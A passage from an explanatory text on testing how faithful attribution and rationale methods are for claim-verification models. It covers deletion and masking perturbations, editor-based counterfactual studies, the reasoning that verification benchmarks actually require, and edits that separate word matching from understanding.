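| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Generated replacement | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

For the instruction-following model, only generated replacements usually looked familiar. Deletion made about 20% of texts unfamiliar when a gradient method chose the words, but 81% when KernelSHAP (a way to estimate Shapley values) chose them. A deletion score could therefore favour KernelSHAP because its deletions produce stranger text.

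The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look, because the test may no longer detect odd text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning weakens the general language knowledge a model needs to detect such text.

One study compared attribution methods by masking the 10% of words each method ranked highest and having a second model, the editor, fill the gaps so as to produce a different label. It masked more words, up to 50%, until the prediction changed. A method that needed fewer changes counted as more faithful. On the fine-tuned model with one of the editors, a gradient method had to mask 33.5% of the words on average, compared with 44.6% for random choices and 45.7% for integrated gradients. For the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat random choices on news topics.

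The study covers reviews and news, and no equivalent result exists for FEVER. With claims, the method would have the same problem as marginalisation. If the target label is "refuted", the editor might change Crawford's four marriages to two, and a good verifier should then reverse its verdict, not move to NEI. If the target is NEI, the editor could instead write "Crawford married several times", which reads naturally and leaves the claim unsettled. People would need to check such replacements, because the editor might introduce a new fact or leave the old one in place.

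### When matching words is enough

A verifier can depend heavily on a passage without understanding it. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the amount of reasoning that verification benchmarks require. They had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on about 30,000 examples from nine datasets, not including FEVER, and kept the 24,100 explanations that reached the correct label. From a sample of 1,000, they identified six kinds of reasoning.

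Finding text that directly states or contradicts the claim was by far the most common task. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, though about half of the cases in one set of news summaries required it. Checking a sequence of steps made up no more than about 0.9% of any dataset.

These figures probably overstate how easy the benchmarks are. Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the roughly 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which likely include many of the harder ones. The figures also rely on explanations that may not be faithful. In one of their examples, a small model trained on these explanations generated text equating 100°C first with 100°F and then with 212°F, and still reached the correct verdict.

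Erasure scores look best on examples that need only text matching. If a claim repeats a sentence from the article, the confidence of a verifier that just counts shared words will drop when that sentence is removed and hold when only that sentence remains. Its rationale would be comprehensive, sufficient and faithful, because the verdict depended on the sentence. The same verifier could fail on a claim that water boils at 100°C when the evidence gives the boiling point as 212°F.

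Two edits would help distinguish word matching from understanding. Rewording "Crawford married four times" as "Crawford had four husbands" should leave the verdict unchanged. Changing it to "Crawford played a woman who married four times" keeps the important words but removes the support, so the verdict should become NEI.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested both kinds of edit on a language model that answers questions from evidence. The model kept its answer after 92.21% of rewordings, but responded correctly to only 69.36% of edits that changed the meaning.
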